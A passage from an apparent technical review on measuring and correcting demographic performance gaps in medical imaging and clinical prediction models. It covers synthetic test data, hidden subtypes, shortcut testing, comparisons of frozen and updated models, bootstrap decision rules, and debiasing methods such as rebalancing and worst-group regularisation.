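The synthetic slices were less reliable for measuring performance itself. In groups with at least 1,500 slices in the small real set, their average error in MCC was 0.178, compared with 0.070 for the real slices. In smaller groups the synthetic slices were more accurate, with an error of 0.081 against 0.183, but an error of 0.08 could still hide a substantial gap or make a false one appear. At the set's average of 90 slices per patient, 1,500 slices correspond to only about 17 people.

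There are also reasons to doubt the perfect ranking. Ibrahim and colleagues drew both real test sets from a pool in which 72% of the slices had been used to train the generator, so the reference was not independent of the synthetic images. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only 37% of the synthetic slices, compared with 20% expected by chance. The study used one generator and one dataset, and it did not establish whether synthetic patients can be used to rank different classifiers. For now, auditors could use such images to decide which groups to recruit more real patients from, but not to report a group's sensitivity.

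### Disease subtypes hidden in an average

A single diagnosis can cover several kinds of disease that look different. A model may find the common kinds but miss a rare or subtle one and still have high average performance. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. In their retrospective tests, a model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

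The collapsed-lung example is more worrying because the model, trained on ChestX-ray14, performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. Its overall AUC for this condition was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. Because 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

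Hidden subtypes can also cause a gap between demographic groups. If one group has more of the subtle fractures, the model will miss more fractures in that group even if it uses no demographic information.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden subtypes in three ways. Experts can list subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but they will miss any they did not think of. A radiologist can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the researchers noticed the chest drains, but a rare subtype may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern. An algorithm can group images with similar internal features and compare the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. It failed on bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in one group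 and 26% in the other.

### When race or skin tone is missing

Many datasets don't record the groups an auditor wants to compare. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-authorised medical AI devices, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups.

The most direct remedy is to ask a sample of patients which group they belong to. Guessing their group from a postcode, a name or the image itself tends to make the measured gap between groups smaller than the true one. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of sick patients and true sensitivities of 90% and 70%, and the guess is right for 80% of each group. The measured sensitivities are then 86% and 74%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. This assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. If the same poor images cause both, the measured gap could be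 too large or too small. Estimates of skin tone from photographs have this problem because they depend on the lighting.

Auditors can also search for groups on which a model performs poorly without demographic records. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) combined the model's predictions with image features from a separate, general-purpose network to sort the images into 15 clusters. They tested the method on chest X-rays with two planted marks, both linked to the diagnosis. The clusters revealed the effect of a mark that an audit of the recorded attributes had missed.

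In the 2026 study, the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across such clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. But the comparison favours the clusters, because the method uses the model's predictions to form them. It can therefore group flagged images together, and the model will have high sensitivity and low specificity in any such cluster. In the least accurate cluster, the model flagged almost every image, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. These extreme figures do not describe how the model performs on a particular kind of patient, but the cluster is still useful to an auditor because 39% of its images did not show an enlarged heart.

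In the 2025 study, the chest X-ray clusters did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity. A search that finds no weak cluster therefore can't rule out a racial disparity. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training encourages networks to ignore differences irrelevant to their task. The features may then lack the differences in image quality that cause the errors. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another method for incomplete records, but a person still has to work out what the members of any group found this way have in common.

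### Looking for the cause of a gap

Once auditors have found a gap, they can compare similar patients from each group. Suppose a model finds 90% of disease on standing X-rays and 70% on bedside ones in both groups. If three quarters of group A's sick patients and one quarter of group B's have standing X-rays, the model's sensitivity is 85% in A and 75% in B. The gap disappears when the auditors match patients by view or reweight both groups to the same mix of views, so the developers know to work on bedside images. The original gap still harms group B, because the model misses more of its disease, so the audit should report both the original and adjusted gaps.

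When Glocker and colleagues resampled the MIMIC-CXR test patients, as described earlier, the false-positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients fell from 25% to 21%, close to the 20% target for the whole population. Resampling did not remove the difference in detecting fluid around the lungs. In CheXpert, the model's sensitivity for this finding afterward was 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients.

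The researchers also swapped the models between the two collections and found much the same gaps. They suggest that the mix of test patients, rather than bias in the models, caused these gaps. Both models may instead have learned the same bias, since in both collections Black patients were younger on average and more often had no finding. Resampling can't correct wrong diagnoses either, so experts would have to relabel the images.

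Auditors often test whether a network's features reveal a patient's race or sex, but a positive result is weak evidence that the network uses that information as a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues could predict race about equally well from a disease model trained on all patients and one trained only on White patients. Even a network with random weights predicted race with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well a characteristic could be recognised and how much the diagnosis depended on it. Like Sharma, they removed the linear trace of each characteristic from a network's features and recorded the fall in diagnostic AUC, repeating this for six networks. Sex was easy to recognise, with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001.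 Heart failure was harder to recognise, at 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018. Removing race lowered it by only 0.0015 on average, although diagnostic AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between racial groups across nine networks.

These results suggest that simple use of race explains little of the gap in AUC. They don't rule out more complicated use, because a nonlinear classifier could still recognise race with an AUC of 0.91 after the removal. A fall in overall AUC is also a poor measure of the harm from a shortcut that shifts all of a small group's scores. Such a shift may hardly change the overall ranking but can move many of the group's patients across the threshold.

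Automated shortcut detectors need checking too. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial data and found that three always reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms. Detectors can also miss a real shortcut, which can be just as hard to notice. When Roy and colleagues gave their own diagnostic the wrong list of suspect features, it identified none of 48 planted causes and gave no sign of a problem.

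### Shortcut testing

Researchers can test whether a subgroup gap depends on a recognisable characteristic by varying how much the model learns about that characteristic and checking whether the gap changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gave a chest X-ray network a second output that predicted age. During training, they used this output to make the shared features either more or less informative about age. They trained 125 versions, with five random starts for each of 25 settings.

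For each version, they measured how accurately its features predicted age and how much its error rates varied with age. If versions that know more about age are consistently less fair, the training procedure probably produces an age shortcut. The researchers summarised the relationship with a rank correlation, in which a negative value points to a shortcut:

| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
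|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same task, sick patients made 11 years older on average | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Same task, ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected results when the researchers strengthened or removed the link between age and disease. It also showed that a model's features can contain information about age without age having much effect on its predictions. Among versions whose features were about equally informative about age, the odds of a flag for patients with the same disease status changed by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data. In a separate experiment, the test detected a racial shortcut in models for an enlarged heart. Some versions were fairer than the original with no loss of AUC.

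Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, and the skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Brown and colleagues nevertheless found no clear sign of an age shortcut. They suggest acne may look different in older patients, or their labels or images may be worse. I would leave open whether the model uses an age shortcut, because the correlation was almost as large as the one they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

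The test can indicate that a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. It needs demographic records, enough patients in each group, and settings that change how much the features reveal about the demographic characteristic. It also examines a training procedure rather than the version in use, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't run it. In an incremental model, the weights from which the latest update starts may already encode the characteristic, so developers who vary only that update may not be able to change the features enough for the test to work.

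## Testing whether a disparity was inherited and whether an update reduced it

To learn whether an update changed a gap between patient groups, developers compare the updated model with the frozen model, the unchanged first version. To learn whether the gap came from the initial training set, they have to replace that set, repeat the same updates and compare the results. Answering both questions takes four models. This table continues the invented example of a model with a 20-point gap in the true-positive rate after two updates:

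| Initial training set | Gap before the updates (frozen model) | Gap after the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 points | 20 points |
| Rebalanced | 9 points | 8 points |

The top row shows that the updates narrowed the gap by 5 points. The right-hand column repeats the earlier comparison, in which 12 of the 20 points were inherited from the first dataset. Before any update, 16 points were inherited, so updating removed only 4 of them. A hospital with only the top row would know that updating had helped, but not that most of the remaining gap came from the first dataset.

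### Scoring both versions on the same patients

When one year's audit is compared with the next, a change in the patients can look like a change in the model. In their 2022 commentary on model maintenance, Davis and colleagues describe a model that uses health records to predict suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, it typically flagged 19 patients for each correct flag. In February 2021 that number was 136 overall but only 22 among the kind of patients it was first used on. The overall number had risen because the hospital had started using the same model on a much broader range of patients.

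Scoring the frozen and updated models on the same patients avoids this problem. Developers must not have used these patients for training or for deciding when to update. The diagnoses also must not depend on which version is in use. If a hospital tests only the patients whom the updated model flags, it never confirms disease in patients whom only the frozen model would have flagged. The frozen model's correct flags in those patients then count as false alarms, which favours the update.

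Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a commercial tuberculosis program on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test. The AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.76 in men. In women it changed from 0.80 to 0.79, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.07 to 0.03, mainly because the software improved for men. But the researchers tested the change within each sex, not the change in the gap, and only 52 of the women had tuberculosis.

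The threshold mattered more than the AUC. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 46%. The new version gave higher scores, so the same threshold raised sensitivity to 96% and cut specificity to 23%. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought both back close to their old values. Comparisons of subgroup gaps should therefore use the threshold that the hospital will apply to each version.

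Most people in that study had a sputum test because a radiologist had judged their X-ray abnormal, so the study provided little evidence about disease that radiologists overlook. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, used 12,890 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka that asked everyone for a sputum sample. They compared two versions each of the programs CAD4TB and qXR. The newer version of each program had a higher AUC in every subgroup, but all four versions did worse in older people and in people with a history of tuberculosis.

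A weakness can recur in successive versions of a model without being inherited. The radiologists in Dhaka also had a lower specificity in people with a history of tuberculosis (38%) than in others (67%). Scars from the earlier illness may make these X-rays harder to read. Neither study established whether the developers had trained the new versions from the old weights, so neither can show that the weakness was inherited.

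Such comparisons will remain scarce as long as few devices are retrained. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* that less than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update that involved retraining on new data.

### Ten years of updates to surgical risk models

A much larger comparison of frozen and updated models used health records rather than images. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance every quarter from 2014, separately for male and female patients and for Black and White patients.

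Monitoring software triggered an update when calibration deteriorated across the whole patient population. A statistical procedure then selected the mildest adequate correction, which could shift all the scores, stretch them or fit a flexible curve. These updates recalibrated the scores without changing the underlying models. The mortality model was updated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

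The study gives no overall count of how often updating helped. These are the comparisons it describes in most detail:

| Prediction | Groups | Measure | Gap with updating, compared with the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Women and men | Accuracy, specificity | Narrower, close to its 2013 size |
| Death | Women and men | Accuracy, specificity | Narrower, but wider than in 2013 |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Accuracy, specificity | No detectable difference in trend |
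| Pneumonia | Black and White patients | Accuracy, specificity | Not closed, though both groups improved |
| Readmission | Black and White patients | Accuracy, calibration | About the same |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Calibration | Wider in later years |
| Readmission | Women and men | Calibration | Wider in later years, but not significantly |

Updating therefore narrowed two of these gaps, left three roughly unchanged and widened two. The wider calibration gaps are less concerning than they appear. The frozen pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating corrected the scores more for men, who accounted for 91% of operations, so the gap widened again.

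The narrower accuracy gaps are also weaker evidence of a reduced disparity than they appear. In 2013, the readmission model was about 10 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 14 points lower for women. It flagged fewer women, and fewer women were readmitted, so its predictions could be correct more often for women even though it missed a larger share of readmitted women than of readmitted men. Updating also lowered the model's overall sensitivity below its 2013 level.

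Each recalibration applied the same correction to everyone, so it could not remove an error specific to one group. Because the initial training set was the same throughout, the study measures the effect of updating but not inheritance. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of prolonged opioid use, similarly found that retraining improved overall performance without eliminating disparities for patients exposed to opioids.

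### Repeated retraining on old and new data

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested retraining itself, again with clinical records and no images. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with several severe episodes of high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies, all using logistic regression. The gaps are differences in the true-positive rate, in percentage points:

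| Strategy | AUC | Sex gap | Age gap | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by caregiver's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Newest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The random sample was about as large as a typical batch, so its higher AUC suggests that variety in the data mattered as well as quantity. According to the text of the paper's April 2026 version, using only the newest batch consistently widened disparities. The table does not support this for sex, where that strategy had the smallest gap. For the other three attributes, the gaps from using only the newest batch were 2 to 5 points wider than with full retraining, but the table gives no margins of error.

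Bilionis and colleagues also counted how often a prediction for the same person and week changed between consecutive versions. The overall rate was between 0 and 7%, but predictions were less stable for some groups. They changed often for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. A gap can therefore stay the same while the model misses different people. Developers can check this by counting, in each group, the sick patients whom the frozen model flagged but the updated model misses.

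Any retraining changes some individual predictions, so an update can change them even when its new data are irrelevant. Siddappa and colleagues therefore compared their update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs.

### Why small samples distort a change in the gap

The gaps in the diabetes study are absolute, meaning that they ignore which group did better. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show that small samples exaggerate absolute gaps, and that this can distort a comparison between a frozen and an updated model. They divide the time under review into T periods and score both models on the same new people in each period. The average change in the gap, in percentage points, is

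D = (100/T) × Σₜ (|g_u(t)| − |g_f(t)|).

Here g_u(t) is the updated model's true-positive rate in one group minus its rate in the other during period t, and g_f(t) is the same difference for the frozen model. The calculation for false-positive rates is identical. A negative D means updating narrowed the gap on average.

Suppose the frozen model has no true gap, but chance makes the measured gap +2 points in one sample and −2 in another. The average is zero if we keep the signs and 2 if we drop them. Dropping the signs affects a model with a large gap much less, because chance rarely reverses the gap's sign.

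In the main example, the frozen model flags 50% of sick people in both groups, while the updated model flags 50% in one and 55% in the other. The true change is an increase of 5 points. These are the average estimates:

| Sick people per period in the two groups | Frozen gap (truly 0) | Updated gap (truly 5) | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | +0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | +1.67 |
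| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | +3.05 |

Even with 2,500 sick people per period, the estimate is on average almost 2 points too low. With ten periods instead of one, the estimates vary less than a third as much but still cluster around 3.05 points. By symmetry, an update that removed a 5-point gap would appear to have reduced it by only about 3 points.

If the gap always favours the same group, auditors can average the signed gaps over all periods before dropping the sign. With ten periods, this would reduce the error in the last row from about 2 points to 0.6. However, this method would let gaps in opposite directions cancel out, which the formula for D prevents.

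Testing both models on the same people usually makes the comparison more precise, because much of the chance variation affects both results and cancels out. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, agreement between the two models' predictions almost halved the variance of D when both gaps favoured the same group, but increased it by about half when the gaps favoured opposite groups.

### When to conclude that a gap has changed

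Auditors also need a rule for turning an uncertain estimate into a conclusion. Ceross and Zhu set a margin of 0.5 percentage points. If the whole 95% interval for the change in the gap lies below −0.5, auditors conclude that the gap fell. If the whole interval lies above 0.5, they conclude that the gap rose. If it lies entirely between these limits, they conclude that any change was within the margin. Every other result is inconclusive.

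The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the audit data and recalculates D each time. The percentile interval contains the middle 95% of the recalculated values, from L to U. The basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate, D̂, and runs from 2D̂ − U to 2D̂ − L. The two intervals have the same width but can cover different values. A third method calculates a basic interval from smaller samples.

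The main comparison used 20 simulated histories of a regularly updated logistic regression model. The researchers audited each history 100 times, with 1,250 new people in each of ten periods. These are the results for the true-positive rate:

| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
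| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller samples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from the percentile to the basic method produced almost five times as many correct conclusions from the same data, but 14 times as many wrong ones. The share of conclusions that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. Thirteen of the basic method's 43 wrong conclusions were that the gap had fallen by more than the margin when it hadn't.

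In one audit, the gap had actually grown by 2.1 points, but the estimate was a fall of 1.9. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to 1.6, so the result was inconclusive. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6, which wrongly indicated a reduction. When the researchers used five million draws instead of 10,000, its upper end was too close to −0.5 to classify, so the number of draws can affect a borderline conclusion.

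The percentile method isn't always more reliable than the basic method. In the 5-point example with 500 and 2,000 sick people, its intervals contained the true change 12% of the time, compared with 69% for the basic method. Even so, 58% of audits using it correctly found an increase and none reached a wrong conclusion, because an interval can underestimate a change and still have the right direction.

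Auditors should choose the method and margin before seeing the results, and test the method on simulated data that resemble their own. They should expect many audits to be inconclusive. Even with 20,000 people per period, the percentile method reached a correct conclusion about the true-positive rate in only 57% of simulated audits. The simulations did not use images, so the best method for an imaging model could differ. But small samples exaggerate absolute gaps for any model that makes yes-or-no decisions.

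### When a gap shrinks because one group does worse

Suppose the frozen model finds 90% of disease in group A and 70% in group B, and the updated model finds 80% and 70%. The gap has halved, but only because the updated model misses ten more of every hundred sick patients in group A. If the updated rates were instead 90% and 80%, D would still be −10, but the update would have improved detection in group B without worsening it in group A.

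Ceross and Zhu found a related problem in US census data, using a model that predicted whether people were employed. Regular updates reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by an average of 0.69 percentage points, but the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represented, the gap increased by 0.53 points instead.

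An audit should therefore report both error rates for each group under the frozen and updated models, and the change in the gap between groups. It should also state which patients the results represent. If the test set includes extra patients from a small group to measure its rates more precisely, auditors need to weight the results before applying them to the whole hospital.

### Predicting which updates would preserve a gap

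In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how an auditor can identify, before an update, which of the models a developer might switch to would have the same gap as the current one. The auditor estimates the gap from the current model's decisions for a sample of people, then searches for models whose gap is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of that estimate. They call these models the prospect class, and distinguish weak auditing, which finds one of them, from strong auditing, which finds them all.

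For weak auditing with N candidate models, they prove that a sample size proportional to

(1/ε²) × log(8N/δ)

is enough, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Halving the tolerance quadruples this number, but doubling the number of candidates adds relatively little.

If there are infinitely many candidate models, the required sample size depends on how many different gaps they can produce. For example, given two people from group A and one from group B, a model has eight ways to decide whom to flag, but these produce only five different gaps. Estimating a gap can therefore require less information than learning every decision. Ajarra and Basu also prove that no sample is large enough if the candidates have unlimited flexibility, so the auditor needs to know what kinds of model the developer might use.

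In principle, this approach could let an auditor approve a range of updates in advance. Its main results concern demographic parity, which is a poor criterion for diagnosis because a new model could flag the same share of each group but detect far fewer of the sick patients in one group. Preserving an existing gap is also inadequate if the gap is large. The theory assumes that the patient population stays the same, and the experiments used criminal justice and student records. A hospital would still have to compare the frozen and updated models on new patients.

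### Repeating the updates from a different initial training set

None of these methods can show where a gap came from. To find out, developers need to use the method in the bottom row of the opening table, which is to train a new first version on an alternative dataset and then repeat every update with the same images and settings.

The two initial training sets should differ only in the skew under investigation. Suppose the original set has 8,000 images from group A and 2,000 from group B. A balanced set can have at most 2,000 from each group, or 4,000 in total. The developers should reduce the original set to match, with 3,200 images from A and 800 from B. Disease prevalence within each group and the mix of scanners should also be the same in both sets. Such differences complicated the results of Bayasi, Ibrahim and their colleagues.

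The developers should choose thresholds the same way for both models. If they originally kept the first version's threshold through every update, they should do so in the repeated sequence too. Otherwise, the test leaves out any bias that came from keeping the old threshold.

Labels are harder to handle, because reusing labels that the original model influenced will probably make the test underestimate inheritance. Developers can generate new pseudo-labels with the alternative first version, but they can't find out what clinicians would have diagnosed if they had seen that version's output.

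### How many times to repeat the training

Two networks trained on the same data can have different subgroup gaps because training involves random choices, such as the order of the images. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Beyond Static Bias* found that the gaps of models trained on CheXpert could fluctuate unpredictably even though the measured bias in the dataset was small and stable. A difference in gaps between one original and one alternative model may therefore be due to chance.

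The number of seeds needed depends on how much the gap varies between training runs. If its standard deviation is σ and the developers want an 80% chance of detecting an inherited part of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each initial training set needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

runs. Suppose σ is 3 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 6 runs per set, a 3-point difference 16 runs, and a 2-point difference 36. Four runs, the number Lee and colleagues used in their experiments on everyday photographs, would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points.

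Because σ isn't known in advance, developers could start with five runs per set, estimate σ from them, and then calculate how many more they need. Ten to twenty runs per set is reasonable if an inherited gap of 3 to 4 points would matter. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, so it is safer to add one or two.

Each run has to repeat the whole sequence, from the first training to the last update, because repeating only the last update from one saved model would miss the variation in earlier stages. With 16 runs for each of two initial training sets, and an initial training and two updates in each run, there are 96 training jobs, which may require too much compute for a large model.

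Results can vary by chance with both the random seed and the choice of training images. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) studies both by retraining each model 100 times, either with only a new seed or with a new sample of training data. Developers can include both sources of variation by drawing a new balanced subset for each run. However, more runs can't make up for a test set with too few sick patients.

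### When the original data are gone

Developers who no longer have the initial training set can train a new model on the later data alone. If the new model has the same 20-point gap, the later data are enough to produce the disparity, and a better initial set might not have prevented it. A smaller gap suggests inheritance, but the gap may also be smaller because the new model, having learned from fewer and less varied images, is worse for everyone. In the diabetes study, models trained only on the newest batch had a lower AUC than those trained on an equally large sample of older and newer data.

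Developers can also test for inheritance by scoring every saved version of the model on the same new patients. If the gap between groups is 3 points in the original model, 4 after the first update and 20 after the second, the second update is the likely source. Gaps of 25, 23 and 20 points would be consistent with inheritance, but also with the model relearning the disparity from each new dataset.

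To separate these explanations, developers can train the first saved version of the model on balanced new data. If the gap disappears, skew in the real updates was probably helping to maintain it. If the gap remains after long training, the old weights are a more likely source, although one group's images could also be harder to read. This test takes fewer resources than the full experiment, but it can't measure how much of the gap was inherited because it doesn't vary the initial training set.

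Even without images or saved models, good records can help. For each version, developers should record:

- the number of sick and healthy patients in each group, by scanner and view
- how they obtained the labels, and whether an earlier model influenced them
- which images they excluded and why
- the starting weights, training settings, seed and threshold.

If these records show, for example, that the disease rate for group B was too low in the initial training set, developers can use the prevalence formula to predict how much too low the model's log-odds for that group should be, then compare the prediction with the group's current calibration. A match would support inheritance but not prove it, since a later dataset could have had the same error.

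Developers can also use the records to imitate the missing dataset. They can draw two sets from a public image collection, one with the recorded skew and one without it, and apply the real updates to models trained on each. The results provide an estimate of how much of that kind of skew remains after those updates. This method can't reproduce biases that nobody recorded, such as one caused by a marking from one of the original scanners.

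## Correcting inherited bias during an update

Developers who find an inherited disparity can try to remove it in the next update, but their options depend on the data they have. If they have all the old images, they can retrain from scratch on a rebalanced set. A small sample of the old images may be enough to correct the model's last layer. Developers who have only new images but know which group each patient belongs to can reweight the training or set a separate decision threshold for each group. Pruning and unlearning need neither old images nor, in principle, group labels. All the evidence comes from controlled experiments on stored images, and apparently none from a model in clinical use.

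### Retraining on rebalanced data

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, and rebalancing the pooled data can also remove part of the original skew. *CheXclusion* (2020) compared classifiers each trained on one of three public chest X-ray collections with a classifier trained on all three. The combined data gave the smallest gaps in true-positive rate between patient groups.

The simplest way to rebalance is to show the network images from small groups more often. In the earlier example, five in six images came from group A, so training favoured a change that lowered group A's average error by 1 unit and raised group B's by 4. If each group supplies half the images, the same change raises the overall error by 1.5 units, so training no longer favours it.

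*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared balancing with more elaborate methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and none of them did more for the worst-off group. Balancing sometimes also gave a higher AUC than training a separate model for each group, perhaps because each separate model has fewer images to train on.

Showing the same images more often doesn't add patients, though. If the pool contains only 20 sick people from group B, the network may memorise them. Balancing also doesn't correct wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the software that labels MIMIC-CXR had an F1 score of only 54% for "no finding" when checked against radiologists' labels.

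### Keeping a balanced sample of old images

For developers who can store a few old images, Lee and colleagues propose group-class balanced greedy sampling. It works alongside an existing update method and requires the diagnosis and patient group for each image:

1. Divide the memory equally among all the combinations of diagnosis and patient group seen so far, counting each task's diagnoses separately.
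2. Store a new image if its combination has not yet filled its share.
3. If the memory is full, delete an image from the largest combination to make room.
4. After the update, retrain only the network's last layer on the stored images.

In the invented example with 1,200 patients, a random memory of 120 images kept two sick members of group B on average. Balanced sampling gives each of the four combinations 30 places, so it keeps all 20 sick members of group B. If an update then adds four more combinations, each combination's share falls to 15 places, and the algorithm deletes old images as new ones arrive until all eight combinations have 15.

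Lee and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with everyday photographs, in which colour was linked to object type to varying degrees. These are the results with 2,000 stored pictures. "Errors after a colour switch" is the misclassification rate they used to measure bias transfer.

| Update method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with balanced sampling | Errors after a colour switch, alone | Errors after a colour switch, with balanced sampling |
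|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 67.8% | 70.8% | 28.3% | 18.0% |
| EWC | 41.1% | 49.8% | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| Replay | 67.9% | 66.3% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| PackNet | 55.0% | 55.1% | 33.8% | 29.2% |

Reliance on colour fell in every case, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The loss was larger in an experiment on faces. With EWC and 320 stored pictures, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed from 28.4 to 16.7 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.7%.

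Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features in the earlier layers may stay biased, because the method normally retrains only the last layer. Salman and colleagues had found that retraining the last layer alone did not completely remove a planted shortcut, even when the new data contradicted it. The ten-task experiment measured the total bias at the end, so it doesn't show how much of the inherited bias the method removed.

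The researchers did not test medical images, where balancing also changes how common illness is in the stored data. In the invented example, 50 of the 110 stored patients are ill, compared with one in ten at the clinic, so the model's scores would need the prevalence correction described earlier.

### Reweighting the new images

When no old images remain, developers can balance the new ones or give more weight to groups with high errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) adjusts these weights throughout training. Other methods penalise a network if its features reveal a patient's group, or if its scores differ between patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis. In the review by Xu and colleagues, 24 of the 43 entries on reducing unfairness changed the training procedure.

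*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ten such methods with ordinary training, using more than 7,000 models trained on ten medical datasets that included X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, in the AUC of the worst-off group or in the AUC gap between groups. This was true both on data like the training data and on data from another source.

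A method that helped moderately, or only with one kind of bias, could have failed this test. With eleven procedures and at most 20 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, a method's average rank had to be more than three places above that of ordinary training for the improvement to be significant.

A simpler step, changing how the final model is chosen, did help. Developers normally train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues first discarded any version if another did better for at least one group and no worse for the others. From the rest, they chose the version with the highest AUC for its worst-off group. This significantly improved the worst-off group's AUC without significantly lowering the overall AUC, and it needs group labels only for the validation set.

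Lee and colleagues tested GroupDRO on an incremental model by combining it with LwF in the object experiment. Errors after a colour switch fell only from 28.3% to 26.1%, compared with 18.0% for balanced sampling. They suggest that tuning both methods at once was difficult.

### Equalising groups by making everyone worse off

A method can close a gap between groups by lowering performance in the better-off group, which philosophers call levelling down. Zhang and colleagues found a worse outcome in models trained to recognise X-rays with no finding. They tested three methods that penalise differences in scores between groups, each at increasing penalty strengths. Strong penalties eliminated the gaps in error rates, but the AUC fell substantially and calibration worsened. No penalty strength improved any performance measure for any group, except that sensitivity sometimes rose at the expense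 of specificity.

Whether equal performance justifies this trade-off depends on what the model is for. Zong and colleagues argue that equality matters most when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. For diagnosis, they favour maximising performance for the worst-off group, since detecting disease in one patient need not disadvantage another. This seems the better aim for most imaging models, although follow-up scans can also be scarce.

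More recent results are less discouraging. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, compare groups by age, race and sex in the same training run. At each step, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average scores and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then pushes these patients' scores away from those of people with the opposite diagnosis. They measured disparity as

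1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR),

where TPR and FPR are a group's true-positive and false-positive rates and 0 means that all groups have equal rates.

On 82,282 images from MIMIC-CXR, the average disparity fell from about 0.25 to 0.13, while AUC fell by only 0.007. Five existing methods, including GroupDRO, also reduced the disparity, to between 0.15 and 0.20. The disparity ratios could improve because performance fell in the best group, but such a small loss of AUC makes a severe fall unlikely.

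These results are compatible with the earlier ones. *MEDFAIR* relied mainly on AUC, which can miss gaps at a shared threshold, whereas Kurian and colleagues measured errors at that threshold. They also removed only about half of the disparity, and the last part of a gap may be the hardest to remove. They included only patients with at least one of three findings and did not test the models at another hospital.

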